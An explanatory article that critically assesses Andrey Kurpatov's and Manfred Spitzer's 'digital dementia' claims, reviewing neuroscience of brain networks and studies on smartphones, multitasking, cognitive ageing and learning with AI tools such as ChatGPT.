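# Andrey Kurpatov's "digital dementia" thesis about screens and AI

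## Who is Andrey Kurpatov, and what does he mean by digital dementia?

Andrey Kurpatov is a Russian psychotherapist, popular author and television presenter associated with the warning that heavy use of phones, feeds and AI tools weakens memory, attention and thinking. This weakening is popularly called digital dementia (цифровая деменция in Russian). The term predates his involvement, and his statements quoted below do not make clear whether he means a disease or a metaphor.

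Kurpatov became known in Russia in the 2000s through self-help books and television. He now works for Sberbank, Russia's largest bank, which also develops AI. В городе N's *Лаборатория нейронаук Сбера* (2026), a news report from July 2026, lists him as scientific head of the bank's laboratory of neuroscience and human behaviour. A week later, Зайцева (2026), in *Опыт, который лечит. Почему специалисты все чаще выбирают психологию*, described him in the newspaper Аргументы и факты as a "врач-психотерапевт", a medical doctor who practises psychotherapy. The date he joined the laboratory is unconfirmed, but he spoke at Sberbank's business breakfast in Davos in January 2020.

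### What the word "dementia" implies

Dementia is a lasting loss of mental abilities, usually from brain disease, severe enough to impair daily life. Someone with dementia may get lost on a familiar street or become unable to manage money, and putting the phone away does not bring the ability back. The Russian psychiatrist Alexey Vilkov drew this line in VSE42.RU's *Психиатр уверяет, что гаджеты не сделают вас слабоумным* (2026). Vilkov rejected the idea that gadgets threaten everyone with early dementia and described the real thing as a severe neurodegenerative disease linked to ageing. (That is a little narrow, since strokes and other damage to blood vessels cause dementia too.)

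Most of what people complain of as digital dementia is closer to cognitive offloading, which means using something outside the head, such as a note, a phone or an AI tool, to do part of a mental task. Using a shopping list is offloading, and so is letting a navigation app choose the turns. A person who never tries to learn a route will probably not know it, but that doesn't mean they are unable to learn it. Suppose two people cannot recite a friend's phone number. One has never needed to memorise it and could do so in a minute, while the other tries repeatedly and fails. Only the second has a memory problem in anything like the medical sense, but a survey question about whether they "forget numbers" would not distinguish between them.

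Arguments that offloading causes lasting harm usually rely on neuroplasticity, the brain's capacity to change its connections and activity with experience. Practice strengthens a skill, so long disuse should weaken it. But the same capacity lets a person relearn, which is a problem for calling the result dementia. Neuroplasticity alone does not establish whether a weakened skill is gone for good. The introduction to an interview in Коммерсантъ's *Мозг на аутсорсинге* (2026) contrasts talk of "digital dementia" and an atrophied will with the view that the brain is merely adapting, and that the change reverses much as a muscle responds to training.

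### From South Korea to Spitzer

People in South Korea used the phrase "digital dementia" in the 2000s to describe forgetfulness and poor concentration among young people who relied heavily on their devices. The German psychiatrist Manfred Spitzer, of the University of Ulm, brought it to a much larger public with his book *Digitale Demenz*, published in summer 2012.

According to a summary on the German medical site DocCheck, Spitzer argues that offloading mental work to computers, smartphones and television weakens memory through disuse. He claims that nerve cells die and that newly grown ones don't survive because they aren't trained. He also likens the addictive potential of digital media to that of alcohol and nicotine. In his view, children and teenagers are harmed most. Their ability to learn drops drastically, and other consequences include reading and attention disorders, anxiety,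 emotional blunting, poor sleep and depression.

These claims need different kinds of evidence. A classroom experiment could show that pupils remember less when a device does the work for them, but not that their nerve cells had died. The cell-death claim is also the one that would justify the word "dementia", because it describes damage rather than a bad habit. Without it, Spitzer would still have an argument about learning, possibly a good one, but the title of his book would be a metaphor.

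Critics attacked this point. Ten years later, in *Zehn Jahre Digitale Demenz*, Spitzer (2022) recalled a storm of outrage unlike any he had met before, and the objection that no data proved a link between digital media and dementia. His editorial, in the neurology and psychiatry journal *Nervenheilkunde*, defends the book, and its subtitle describes the outcome as he sees it: "Vom Shitstorm zum Mainstream" ("From Shitstorm to Mainstream"). Wider worry does not by itself supply the data on dementia that critics asked for, though the subtitle may be right about opinion, since many people who would have laughed in 2012 now worry about children and screens.

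Spitzer's idea had entered Russian academic writing before Kurpatov went to Davos. *Преодоление клипового мышления у современных студентов* (Нечунаев, 2018) draws on Spitzer and another neuropsychiatrist, Theo Compernolle. It is about students and "clip thinking", a Russian expression for taking in the world as short, disconnected fragments. The article discusses цифровое слабоумие, "digital feeble-mindedness", and информационная псевдодебильность, roughly "information-induced pseudo-disability". Слабоумие is the older, everyday Russian word for dementia, so the first term is very nearly a translation of Spitzer's title. The "pseudo" in the second seems to imply that the students only look impaired, which is a much weaker claim than Spitzer's claim that cells die.

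Kurpatov did not invent the idea, and a Russian speaker in 2020 had at least two versions of it to choose from. One describes brain damage, so the deficits should persist after the devices go away. The other describes people who function below their ability because of how they read, study and spend their time, which leaves room for a fairly quick recovery.

### What Kurpatov has said about screens

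The Davos talk is the obvious place to find out which version Kurpatov holds. A film of it circulated widely online, the Russian press covered it, and Kurpatov has also published books on the subject. The second-hand quotation and press comment discussed below are no substitute for these sources. They do not settle the main points of his thesis: how many hours of use he considers harmful, who he thinks is most at risk, whether he believes the harm reverses, and what he advises people to do about it. Second-hand lists of his claims also circulate, but a summary can easily turn a metaphor into a diagnosis, and it is unclear which of the two he means by "digital dementia".

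One definition is attributed to Kurpatov by name, but it is of a different phrase, цифровой аутизм (digital autism). *Цифровой (информационный) аутизм и его последствия*, an undated leaflet for parents on the website of a school in Nizhnevartovsk, quotes him as calling it a state in which people cannot sustain long psychological contact with one another and take no interest in another person's inner world. The leaflet gives no date or occasion for the quotation, so it is weak evidence for his exact words.

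If the wording is right, digital autism is a claim about relationships, not about memory, reasoning or concentration. A person could fit the definition and still have an excellent memory, so the term is not a synonym for digital dementia, and its definition can't be used to infer what Kurpatov means by digital dementia.

The definition does suggest, though, that Kurpatov may use medical words metaphorically. Autism is a developmental condition that begins in early childhood, and using a phone does not cause it. The quoted definition takes one trait that the public associates with autism, difficulty in connecting with others, and applies it to people in general, without mentioning early development. If he uses "dementia" the same way, he would mean that heavy users resemble people with dementia in some respect, and the objection that screens have not been shown to cause brain disease would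 largely not apply to his claim. This is a guess from one second-hand quotation, and Spitzer uses the same kind of phrase quite literally.

The leaflet makes stronger claims than the definition does. Its subtitle says virtual life makes people "stupid and cruel". The text says that digital autism arises when virtual reality comes to matter more than real life, and that people who compare themselves with images on a screen can fall into deep depression. None of these claims appear in the quotation from Kurpatov, but readers could easily attribute them to him, so his words should be kept separate from the leaflet's commentary.

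### What Kurpatov has said about AI

In July 2026 Sberbank's laboratory released the results of a survey of Russian attitudes to AI, and В городе N printed a comment from Kurpatov that contained no warning about AI. He described a shift from idealisation to a balanced understanding and called it the mark of a more mature digital culture. He said the laboratory's task is to make dealing with AI simpler, so that people can use it confidently in different fields without feeling anxious about increasingly complex systems.

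The laboratory ran the survey in 2019, 2022 and 2025, each time polling about a thousand residents of cities with more than 100,000 people. Respondents rated AI on 14 pairs of opposites, such as "transparent" against "foggy". In 2019 most saw it as an understandable and predictable algorithm. Positive ratings mostly peaked in 2022, as generative AI came to market. In 2025 people still considered AI useful and progressive, but less transparent and less controllable. More than 80% supported its further development.

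Kurpatov interprets those numbers as a sign of a "mature digital culture", but declining trust would fit about as well. The share who would choose a human over a chatbot rose from 61% in 2019 to 69% in 2025, and only 16% approved of using AI in medical diagnosis. The survey measured opinions of AI rather than cognitive ability, so it isn't evidence for or against digital dementia. The respondents were aged 18 to 55 and all actively used smartphones and the internet, which leaves out the children Spitzer worries about most, the older people most likely to have actual dementia, and any comparison group of non-users.

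The worry about skills that appears in the results is about jobs. In 2019, 47% of respondents aged 18 to 30 considered their knowledge and skills vulnerable to automation, a figure that has since fallen to 39%. These people fear that a machine will do their work better than they can, whereas the digital dementia argument is that people become less capable because machines do the work for them.

Alexander Vedyakhin, Sberbank's first deputy chairman, came closest to that argument in the same report. He said professional competence remains essential because a human sets the task, supervises the work and interprets the result, and that the main thing is to decide what to delegate to AI and what to keep. This is a point about cognitive offloading, though he did not use the term. It could easily be extended to say that people who delegate too much may lose the competence they need to check the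 machine, but neither he nor Kurpatov made that argument.

Kurpatov's July 2026 comment does not support the claim that he has extended the case against screens to chatbots. It also does not show that he has changed his mind or that he sees no danger in AI. He was commenting on research by his employer, which has an interest in people feeling comfortable with AI. Someone can also want people to use a tool calmly and still believe that overuse dulls them.

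## How does Kurpatov explain the harm, and do his sources support him?

In Davos, Kurpatov explained the harm as competition between brain networks, according to Полякова, a student whose undated worksheet answers questions about a video of the talk. In her account, constantly consuming content activates the central executive network, brain regions that are active when a person concentrates on a demanding task, and activity then drops in the areas responsible for thinking. The brain goes into a kind of "hibernation", and people think in stereotypes and stop developing.

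A student's worksheet is weak evidence of anyone's exact words, and Kurpatov's books may make the argument more carefully. Полякова doesn't report him saying outright that the brain cannot take in information and think at the same time, but the argument depends on something close to that. If people can think while they read or watch, then doing a lot of either needn't reduce how much they think.

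The argument also has to assume that the effect of scrolling outlasts the scrolling and adds up over months or years, because a single hour of little thinking would not stop the brain from developing.

Kurpatov apparently extends the argument from individuals to society. Полякова attributes to him the view that a shift to a "horizontal society" makes people worse at learning, and suggests this is because hierarchies used to pass knowledge from older people to younger ones. Her worksheet also covers the loss of "distal vision", the ability to picture a distant future, and how this could damage an economy. Evidence about brain networks can't establish these claims, which are about schools, families and labour markets.

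### What brain scans show

The second network, the default mode network, is a set of brain regions that is more active when a person daydreams, remembers or reflects than during many tasks that require attention to the outside world. The third, the salience network, detects what matters and is thought to help switch between the other two.

Researchers discovered the default mode network more or less by accident, when they noticed that certain brain regions went quieter as volunteers in a scanner started a task. Marcus Raichle and colleagues named the pattern in *A default mode of brain function* (2001). The neuroscientist Vinod Menon played a central part in defining the network two years later, according to Stanford's introduction to an interview with him, *Why do our minds wander?*, which also says that people spend as much as half of their waking time mind-wandering. Menon argues that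 daydreaming may be central to creativity and a sense of self, but also to many psychiatric disorders, so more of it isn't automatically better.

The networks tend to alternate. In *The human brain is intrinsically organized into dynamic, anticorrelated functional networks* (2005), Michael Fox and colleagues scanned people at rest and found that default mode activity tended to fall when activity in attention regions rose, and vice versa. Part of this may be an artefact, since Kevin Murphy and colleagues showed in 2009 that removing the whole brain's average signal, a common processing step, can itself create negative correlations. In *A critical role for the right fronto-insular cortex* (2008), Devarajan Sridharan, Daniel Levitin and Menon studied what drives the switch. They found that part of the salience network became active before the other two networks switched, both when people heard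 a break between movements of a symphony and when they spotted an odd item in a series of pictures.

So Kurpatov starts from real neuroscience. The trouble is with the step from "these networks alternate" to "consumption shuts down thinking".

The central executive network supports much of our thinking, which is a problem for Kurpatov's explanation. It is active when someone does mental arithmetic, compares two arguments or plans a chess move. The default mode network supports other kinds of thinking, including memory, imagination and reflection. If scrolling did keep the central executive network active all day, it would be hard to describe the brain as hibernating.

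The networks also work together. In *Experience sampling during fMRI reveals default network and executive system contributions to mind wandering* (2009), Kalina Christoff and colleagues interrupted people during a dull task to ask where their attention was. Both networks were active when people's minds had wandered, which doesn't fit easily with an either/or rule.

Taking in content doesn't always quiet the default mode network, either. In *Dynamic reconfiguration of the default mode network during narrative comprehension* (2016), Erez Simony and colleagues played volunteers a spoken story, either intact or scrambled. Listeners' default mode regions showed a shared pattern when the story made sense, and much less so when it was scrambled. This gives Kurpatov a better argument than the one in the worksheet. The harm, if there is any, might come from fragments that never form a coherent whole,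 in which case a two-hour film would be fine and two hours of fifteen-second clips might not be. But Simony's team didn't study feeds, and a weaker response to scrambled speech isn't damage.

In *Media multitasking and failures of attention in everyday life*, Brandon Ralph and colleagues (2014) found that people who more often used several media at once reported more mind-wandering. If phones crowded out reflection, we would expect heavy users to report less. These were self-reports, and mind-wandering isn't necessarily reflection, but the result fits poorly with a theory in which phones leave the brain's daydreaming network no time to become active.

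Finally, the scans cover seconds or minutes. Brain networks alternate in everyone, including people who have never owned a phone, so alternation can't show that a phone has changed anyone permanently. In Коммерсантъ's interview, Alexander Maksimenko, a professor at Moscow's Higher School of Economics, describes a "dilemma of reversibility", which is whether a person's abilities would return to their original level if the smartphone went away tomorrow. Only a study that follows people over time can answer that.

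### The studies attributed to the talk

Полякова lists four pieces of evidence from Kurpatov, with few names and no titles, so matching them to published work involves some guessing.

Kurpatov says that 40% of children under 10 in the United States and Russia are almost constantly online, but the source of this figure is untraced. In *Teens, Social Media & Technology 2018*, a Pew Research Center survey, 45% of Americans aged 13 to 17 said they were online almost constantly. The 40% figure may be a garbled version of that result, or it may come from a different survey. Until the original is found, the figure is too uncertain to repeat as a fact about young children.

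Kurpatov also cites a 2018 study linking phone time to depressive thoughts and suicidal tendencies. This is probably *Increases in Depressive Symptoms, Suicide-Related Outcomes, and Suicide Rates*, by Jean Twenge and colleagues, which used surveys of more than 500,000 teenagers. Those who spent more time on new media reported more symptoms. But the surveys measured screen time and mood at the same moment, so they can't show which caused the other, and unhappy teenagers may well spend more time on their phones.

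In *The association between adolescent well-being and digital technology use*, Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed data from the same American survey programmes and a British one. Across thousands of defensible analyses, technology use explained at most 0.4% of the variation in well-being. That is a very small average association, though it doesn't rule out serious harm to some teenagers. The dispute is also about mood, so even if Twenge's team were entirely right, their findings wouldn't show weakened memory or reasoning.

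Polyakova describes an Israeli study in which people who began using smartphones then showed more symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD), more social wariness, aggression and inner tension. The description resembles *Answering the missed call* (2017), by Aviad Hadar and colleagues, who compared 16 heavy smartphone users with 35 people who had never used one. The heavy users were more impulsive and hyperactive, and did worse at a number task. The team then gave smartphones to randomly chosen non-users for three months and kept the rest as a control group.

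That second stage is the kind of test Kurpatov needs, because random assignment deals with reverse causation. The new owners got worse at the number task and changed on measures of social thinking. The difference in hyperactivity, though, came from comparing existing heavy users with non-users, who may have differed all along. If this is the study Kurpatov meant, the worksheet has merged the two stages. The experiment was also very small and short, with 35 people divided between two groups for three months. Hadar's team detected no memory impairment, which matters for an argument about digital dementia.

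### Phones on the desk

Полякова cites the remaining item as "Word и BASA 2017" and describes it as a study of how a phone's location affects working memory and fluid intelligence. It is almost certainly *Brain Drain* (2017), whose first author is Adrian Ward and whose last is Maarten Bos.

Ward and colleagues tested nearly 800 people in two experiments. In the first, students silenced their phones and left them face down on the desk, in a pocket or bag, or in another room. They then did a memory task while solving sums, and a set of visual reasoning puzzles. Students whose phones were in another room did best, and those with phones on the desk did worst. In the second experiment, it made no difference whether the phone was switched on, and having it nearby mainly lowered the scores of people who said they depended heavily on their phones. A test of sustained attention showed no effect. Ward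 and colleagues proposed that ignoring a phone uses some of a person's limited attention.

The replication record is mixed. *Reexamining the "brain drain" effect* (Ana Ruiz Pardo and John Paul Minda, 2022) repeated the second experiment and found that the phone's location had no effect, even among the more dependent users. *Does the Brain Drain Effect Really Exist?* (Tobias Böttger, Michael Poschik and Klaus Zierer, 2023) pooled the research and found that having a phone nearby lowered scores by about a fifth of a standard deviation on average, which would put the typical person with a phone nearby at about the 42nd percentile of those without one. Douglas Parry's 2024 meta-analysis, *Does the Mere Presence of a Smartphone Impact Cognitive Performance?*, found only a small effect on working memory and no reliable effect on the other abilities it covered.

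The worksheet's lesson is "the further the phone, the better the cognitive abilities". For an exam or a difficult report, this advice is easy to follow and probably harmless. Polyakova agrees from experience, because she wants to check notifications when the phone is near. Ward studied a different problem, since his volunteers' phones were silent. Notifications may be the bigger problem. *The attentional cost of receiving a cell phone notification* (Cary Stothart and colleagues, 2015) found that alerts disrupted performance even when people didn't look at them.

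Ward's experiments can't support the network argument. Nobody in them was scrolling, so they didn't test the effects of constant consumption. The suggested remedy is to put the phone in the next room, which takes about ten seconds. A deficit that goes away that easily is very unlike dementia.

### Multitasking and searchable facts

Two other famous experiments often come up in arguments like Kurpatov's. Neither is among the four items in the worksheet, and it is unconfirmed whether he cites them elsewhere.

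For *Cognitive control in media multitaskers* (2009), Eyal Ophir, Clifford Nass and Anthony Wagner surveyed 262 students about how often they used several media at once, then compared the heaviest and lightest multitaskers. In one task, students had to notice whether a red rectangle had rotated while ignoring blue ones. Extra blue rectangles worsened the performance of the heavy multitaskers but not the light ones. The heavy multitaskers were also slower to switch between tasks, which was surprising because they supposedly get more practice at it.

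Later studies have found a smaller effect. In 2017, Wisnu Wiradhany and Mark Nieuwenstein tried twice to replicate the result, with little success, and pooled 39 effects from earlier work. The average effect was small, and it was no longer statistically significant after they corrected for the tendency of small studies to report large effects. In 2021, Parry and Daniel le Roux reviewed a decade of research and again found a small association.

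Even a solid association wouldn't show that multitasking causes distractibility, since distractible people may be drawn to multitasking. Kep Kee Loh and Ryota Kanai (2014) found that heavier multitaskers had less dense grey matter in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region that helps control attention, but they scanned each person only once, so they couldn't tell whether multitasking caused the difference. Susanne Baumgartner and colleagues (2017) followed Dutch adolescents over time and found that multitasking predicted later attention problems in the younger adolescents but not in the older ones. This is some of the best support for Kurpatov's worry about children, although the study measured self-reported attention problems, not dementia.

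The experiment on searchable facts comes from *Google Effects on Memory* (2011), by Betsy Sparrow, Jenny Liu and Daniel Wegner. In one part, people typed trivia into a computer, and half believed it would save their entries while the other half believed it would erase them. Those who expected the facts to be saved remembered fewer of them. In another part, people remembered which folder held a fact better than they remembered the fact itself.

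In another part of the research, hard questions seemed to make people think of computers. Colin Camerer and colleagues (2018) failed to reproduce this result when they repeated 21 experiments from *Nature* and *Science*. The saving effect has held up better, but Joanna Schooler and Benjamin Storm (2021) found it only when people trusted the computer to keep the file. A 2024 meta-analysis by Chen Gong and Yang Yang reported an overall "Google effect", but it combined quite different outcomes, including how highly people rated their own knowledge.

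This is cognitive offloading, and it looks fairly sensible. *Saving-Enhanced Memory* (Storm and Stone, 2015) found that people who saved one list of words were then better at learning the next. Sparrow's volunteers could still memorise trivia, but they made less effort when they thought they wouldn't need to.

### The "139 studies"

Russian writers also cite a large international research programme that supposedly settled the matter. Авдеева and Корнилова, two education specialists at a medical university in Krasnoyarsk, claim in *Влияние цифровой электронной среды на когнитивные функции школьников и студентов* (2022) that scientists from Harvard, Oxford, Manchester and elsewhere worked under J. Firth for almost twenty years, published 139 papers, and proved that the digital environment changes young people's brains.

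The supposed programme is a single review article, *The "online brain"* (2019), by Joseph Firth and colleagues in *World Psychiatry*. The figure of 139 is the number of entries in its reference list, which includes a 1963 article by the behaviourist B. F. Skinner, research on hunter-gatherer camps, and a study of how wild birds respond to losing a flockmate. The Krasnoyarsk article also credits Wegner's 1987 work with proving that multitasking lowers cognitive ability, but the 1987 Wegner entry in Firth's list is about how groups share the job of remembering.

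The review itself is more cautious. It argues that internet use may alter attention, memory and social life, but treats the long-term consequences as largely unknown. In one experiment it discusses, fifteen minutes of online shopping temporarily narrowed people's attention, whereas reading a magazine did not. In another, playing an online role-playing game for six weeks reduced grey matter in a region involved in impulse control and decisions. Avdeeva and Kornilova repeat that result, but Firth's list also contains a trial by Simone Kühn and colleagues in which two months of playing *Super Mario* increased grey matter in several regions. Such changes show neuroplasticity, but on their own they don't show whether anyone thinks better or worse.

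The worksheet doesn't list Firth's review among Kurpatov's sources, so the invented programme shouldn't be held against him.

### A stronger version of the argument

Kurpatov would still have a reasonable case without his claims about the default mode network and other brain networks. Attention is limited. People who try to do two demanding things at once usually do at least one of them worse, and a notification in the middle of a difficult paragraph distracts even someone who ignores it. Time is also limited. A teenager who spends five hours a day on short videos has less time for reading, arguing and being bored.

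Skills also fade without practice. In *Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (1998), Winfred Arthur and colleagues reviewed decades of experiments and found that people lost more skill the longer they went without practice, and lost more on mental tasks than on physical ones. Someone who hasn't read a long book in ten years will probably find the next one difficult. A child who never learned to read one is worse off, because there is no old skill to recover. This seems the most serious form of the worry.

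This version makes different predictions from the one about hibernation. It implies that the damage should be specific, so people who stop navigating should get worse at navigating but not at arithmetic. The content should matter more than the screen, since someone reading a novel on a phone is still practising reading. This version also allows for recovery. Hermann Ebbinghaus showed in the 1880s, by memorising lists of nonsense syllables, that relearning something forgotten usually takes less time than learning it the first time.

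## Do digital devices and AI tools cause lasting mental decline?

A low score on a memory test might mean that someone is distracted, out of practice or ill, and arguments about screens and AI often fail to distinguish between these causes. A dip in performance during or just after using a device should pass once the person puts the device away. People can usually relearn a skill they have lost through disuse, but practice doesn't reverse dementia.

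Many experiments on AI tools measure whether people learn anything new while an AI is helping them, which is slightly different from measuring mental decline. A pupil who never learned to solve equations has a real problem, but it isn't a decline because the pupil never had the skill.

### Dementia in older adults

The largest body of evidence on dementia weighs against the digital dementia thesis. Benge and Scullin (2025), in *A meta-analysis of technology use and cognitive aging*, pooled 57 studies of 411,430 adults over 50, whose average age at the start was about 69. They tested the digital dementia hypothesis against the "technological reserve" hypothesis, which holds that using technology helps preserve mental abilities. The odds of cognitive impairment were 58% lower among people who used digital technology (odds ratio 0.42).

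A 58% reduction in odds means a smaller reduction in cases. If 20 of every 100 non-users have cognitive impairment, their odds are 20 to 80, or 0.25. Multiplying by the odds ratio of 0.42 gives users odds of 0.105. Dividing 0.105 by 1.105 converts those odds to a risk of 9.5%, or between 9 and 10 of every 100 users. The 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio is 0.35 to 0.52, which in this example gives a risk between 8% and 11.5%.

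This is a big difference, but technology may not have caused it. Dementia usually develops slowly, and people in the early stages may struggle with passwords and online forms long before they are diagnosed. Some of them stop using computers. A researcher who then compares users with non-users will find more impairment among the non-users, even if computers have no effect on the brain. This is reverse causation, and studies that measure technology use and cognition at the same time can't rule it out.

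Studies that follow people over time are less prone to reverse causation. From these, Benge and Scullin calculated a hazard ratio of 0.74, meaning that users reached cognitive decline at about three quarters of the rate of non-users. That is a much weaker association than 0.42. The two figures come from different measures and partly different studies, so we can't use the gap between them to work out how much reverse causation there is, but we would expect a gap in this direction if there were a fair amount. Following people doesn't remove the problem completely, because the studies lasted about six years on average, while the brain changes of Alzheimer's disease can begin a decade or more before anyone notices symptoms.

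Computer users also tend to be richer, healthier and better educated. Benge and Scullin found that the association remained after they adjusted for these differences, and that it also appeared in the highest-quality studies. Adjusting for income does little to rule out reverse causation, though.

An American cohort study, *Technology Activities and Cognitive Trajectories Among Community-Dwelling Older Adults*, illustrates the difficulty of separating cause from effect. Older people who stopped shopping online had a faster decline in episodic memory, the memory for events. Those who took up online banking or social media had a slower decline in orientation, which covers abilities such as knowing the date. Online shopping may exercise the memory, but people whose memory is failing also have good reason to stop shopping online, and those who start banking online in old age are probably doing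 quite well already.

Other reviews find a similar pattern. *The Associations Between Digital Exclusion and Physical or Cognitive Function* pooled two cohort studies that measured dementia itself and found that digitally excluded older adults developed it at a higher rate than their connected peers (hazard ratio 1.78). *Associations of internet use and specific patterns with cognitive function*, another systematic review, includes a study by Li and colleagues in which people who took up digital technology during the follow-up had a lower risk of mild cognitive impairment. In the studies gathered for *From screens to cognition*, computer use was associated with less decline, while the results for television were mixed. Spitzer's argument covers both computers and television, as would any general warning about "screens".

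This evidence makes a large harmful effect on this generation hard to believe, because reverse causation and the advantages of computer users would have to be strong enough to both hide the harm and produce an apparent benefit. It doesn't prove that computers protect the brain.

However, as Benge pointed out in a statement from UT Austin, the people who brought about the digital revolution are only now reaching the age at which dementia becomes a serious risk. Most of them first used computers as adults, after they had finished school. A child who was ten when the first iPhone came out in 2007 is about 29 today, and won't reach the average starting age in the meta-analysis until the mid-2060s. So there are no data on dementia in old age among people who grew up with smartphones, and it is a guess to predict either that they will face an epidemic or that they will be fine.

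### "Your Brain on ChatGPT"

ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so it is far too early to know whether decades of using AI affect the risk of dementia. The best-known study of AI and the brain, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna, Hauptmann et al., 2025), covers four months. It had 54 participants in three groups. One group wrote essays with ChatGPT, another with a search engine, and the third with no tools.

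According to Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the participants were students aged 18 to 39 from universities around Boston, and they had 20 minutes to write an essay answering a question like "should we always think before we speak?" Each wore a cap of electrodes for electroencephalography (EEG), which picks up voltage changes from the brain. The researchers used it to estimate connectivity, or how coordinated activity in different parts of the brain seemed to be. Connectivity was strongest in the students without tools and weakest in those with ChatGPT. The ChatGPT users also struggled to quote from their own essays and felt less ownership of them.

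These results are about performance during and just after use, and they aren't very surprising, since people remember less of a text they didn't write. The more worrying claim comes from a fourth session, for which only 18 participants returned. Those who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it on a topic they had already covered. Their connectivity rose, but not to the level of students who had worked unaided from the start.

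Kosmyna's team calls the suspected harm "cognitive debt". The metaphor comes from software. *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) recounts that in 1992 Ward Cunningham compared shipping immature code to taking on debt, because it saves time now and causes trouble later. Other researchers have since used "cognitive debt" for a cycle in which students delegate, get worse at working alone and so delegate more, and for a software team's fading understanding of its own system. In all these uses the harm builds up over time, but the evidence of a build-up in Kosmyna's study comes mostly from those 18 people.

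In a comment on the study, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) praised the team for collecting a valuable dataset but listed many problems. They calculated that the design needed about 159 participants. They couldn't tell how the team had chosen which of its many EEG comparisons to run, or whether it had corrected properly for running so many. The original paper also contradicts itself about which group quoted more accurately in the final session. The search engine group could quote their essays about as well as the group with no tools, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that people build up more cognitive debt the more they hand over to a tool.

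Another weakness of the final session is that the former ChatGPT users were writing without help for the first time in the experiment, whereas the comparison group had practised doing so. Adam Green, a neuroscientist at Georgetown University, told Scientific American that rewriting an essay on a familiar topic might also draw on different mental resources from starting a new one. Low connectivity isn't necessarily bad, either. Kosmyna herself said that high connectivity can mean deeper engagement, but also inefficiency or overload.

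Kosmyna has been more careful than many of the people who cite her. In *FAQ for "Your Brain on ChatGPT"*, Kosmyna and Hauptmann (2025) answer "No!" when asked whether AI makes people dumber, and ask journalists to avoid the terms "brain rot" and "brain damage". The experiment included no diagnosis of disease, so it can't support a claim about dementia.

### Learning with an AI

Schools offer better evidence because researchers can test pupils without the AI. *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani et al., 2024) describes a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school. A teacher reviewed a topic, the pupils practised problems, and then they took an exam without any help. During practice, some classes had only their books and notes. Others had GPT Base, which worked much like ordinary ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor, which was given the correct solutions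 and teachers' notes on common mistakes, and was instructed to give hints instead of answers.

Pupils with GPT Base did 48% better than the control group on the practice problems, but 17% worse on the exam. Those with GPT Tutor did 127% better on the practice problems and about the same as the control group on the exam. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning*, an earlier version of the paper, reports that the control group averaged 32 out of 100 on the exam and that pupils with GPT Base scored about 5 points lower.

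The pupils often asked GPT Base for the answer, and it was right only about half the time, but its mistakes don't seem to explain the poor exam results. Bastani's team concluded that pupils did poorly mainly because they relied on it instead of thinking the problems through. The GPT Base group did not believe they had learned less. The exam came straight after the practice, so it measured what pupils had learned in that session. It couldn't show whether they caught up later, and it didn't show that they lost mathematics they already knew.

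*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) found a similar drop in adults after only 10 to 15 minutes of AI use. For a series of experiments, the researchers recruited 1,222 people online and gave some of them GPT-5 for a set of problems, then removed it without warning. In the first experiment, people who had lost the AI solved 57% of the final fraction problems, against 74% in the control group. They also skipped more problems.

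That gap was probably inflated by how participants were screened. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three practice problems, but people who couldn't do fractions at all could pass by asking GPT-5. When the team screened everyone beforehand in a second experiment, the gap shrank to 71% for the AI group against 77% for the control group, and the difference in skipping was no longer statistically significant. In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, the AI group again scored lower, at 76% against 89%. People who asked for answers outright did worst, while those who asked for hints did about as well as the control group. But participants chose how to use the AI, so other differences between them could explain this result.

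Liu and colleagues suggest that quick answers make unaided work feel harder, which could become a habit. Annoyance might also explain some of the effect, because participants lost a very good assistant halfway through an online task and their pay didn't depend on getting the answers right. The researchers tested people immediately, so they don't know whether the effect lasts for hours, let alone years.

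Other experiments have found benefits. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay about it. On a test taken without AI, students who had been allowed to use it scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the control group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead, and they wrote better essays unaided.

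Most of the AI users in this experiment asked the chatbot to explain things. Only 9% mainly had it do the work, and their advantage in essay quality had gone a week later. *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort* (Fischer, Rau and Rilke, 2025) also found gains among 334 university students preparing for an exam. In *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues, 2026), 1,174 adults in Argentina answered a boss's email about a business problem, some of them using AI. Those who had used AI did no worse than the others on follow-up questions without it, and the less educated among them did slightly better. The questions came immediately and were about the same problem, so they tested whether people had understood what they submitted.

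The results for computer programming are more mixed. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 students, those who used AI did better on the task but retained less 48 hours later. Researchers pooled ten studies for *A meta-analysis of the effect of generative AI on productivity and learning* (2026) and found a small average benefit for learning to program, 0.14 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.47, which is compatible with modest harm or a fairly large benefit. They also note that results may depend on whether students could use the AI during the test, and a test taken with AI is a poor measure of what the student knows.

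How people use AI seems to matter more than whether they use it. But the experiments that found benefits don't fully reflect how students can use AI at home. Contractor and Reyes gave both groups the same amount of time, and the students with AI used it to read and search more. At home, a student can get the answer in ten seconds and do something else.

### Evidence over years

*Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) uses ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform, to compare word problems, which students can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require moving parts of a graph on the screen. Over the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release, time spent on word problems fell relative to the graph problems by 27% among college students and 31% among high-school students, with no detectable change among fifth-graders. In placement tests,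 students sped up on word problems only when unsupervised, so they hadn't simply become faster at mathematics.

The team then used questions from supervised tests to check what students remembered. The odds of answering a word problem correctly fell by 25% relative to graph problems. If students used to get 60 out of 100 right, they would now get about 53. In unsupervised tests the odds rose sharply, which is hard to explain without AI.

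This is the most worrying result so far, because it comes from ordinary studying over nearly three years. It is less certain than the millions of records suggest, because the analysis of supervised questions used only 6,698 answers and its confidence interval runs from a 2% to a 44% fall in the odds. The researchers also inferred AI use from the type of problem rather than observing it directly. They compared successive groups of students, and a student in 2025 who knows less algebra than a student in 2019 has probably learned less of it and could presumably still learn it.

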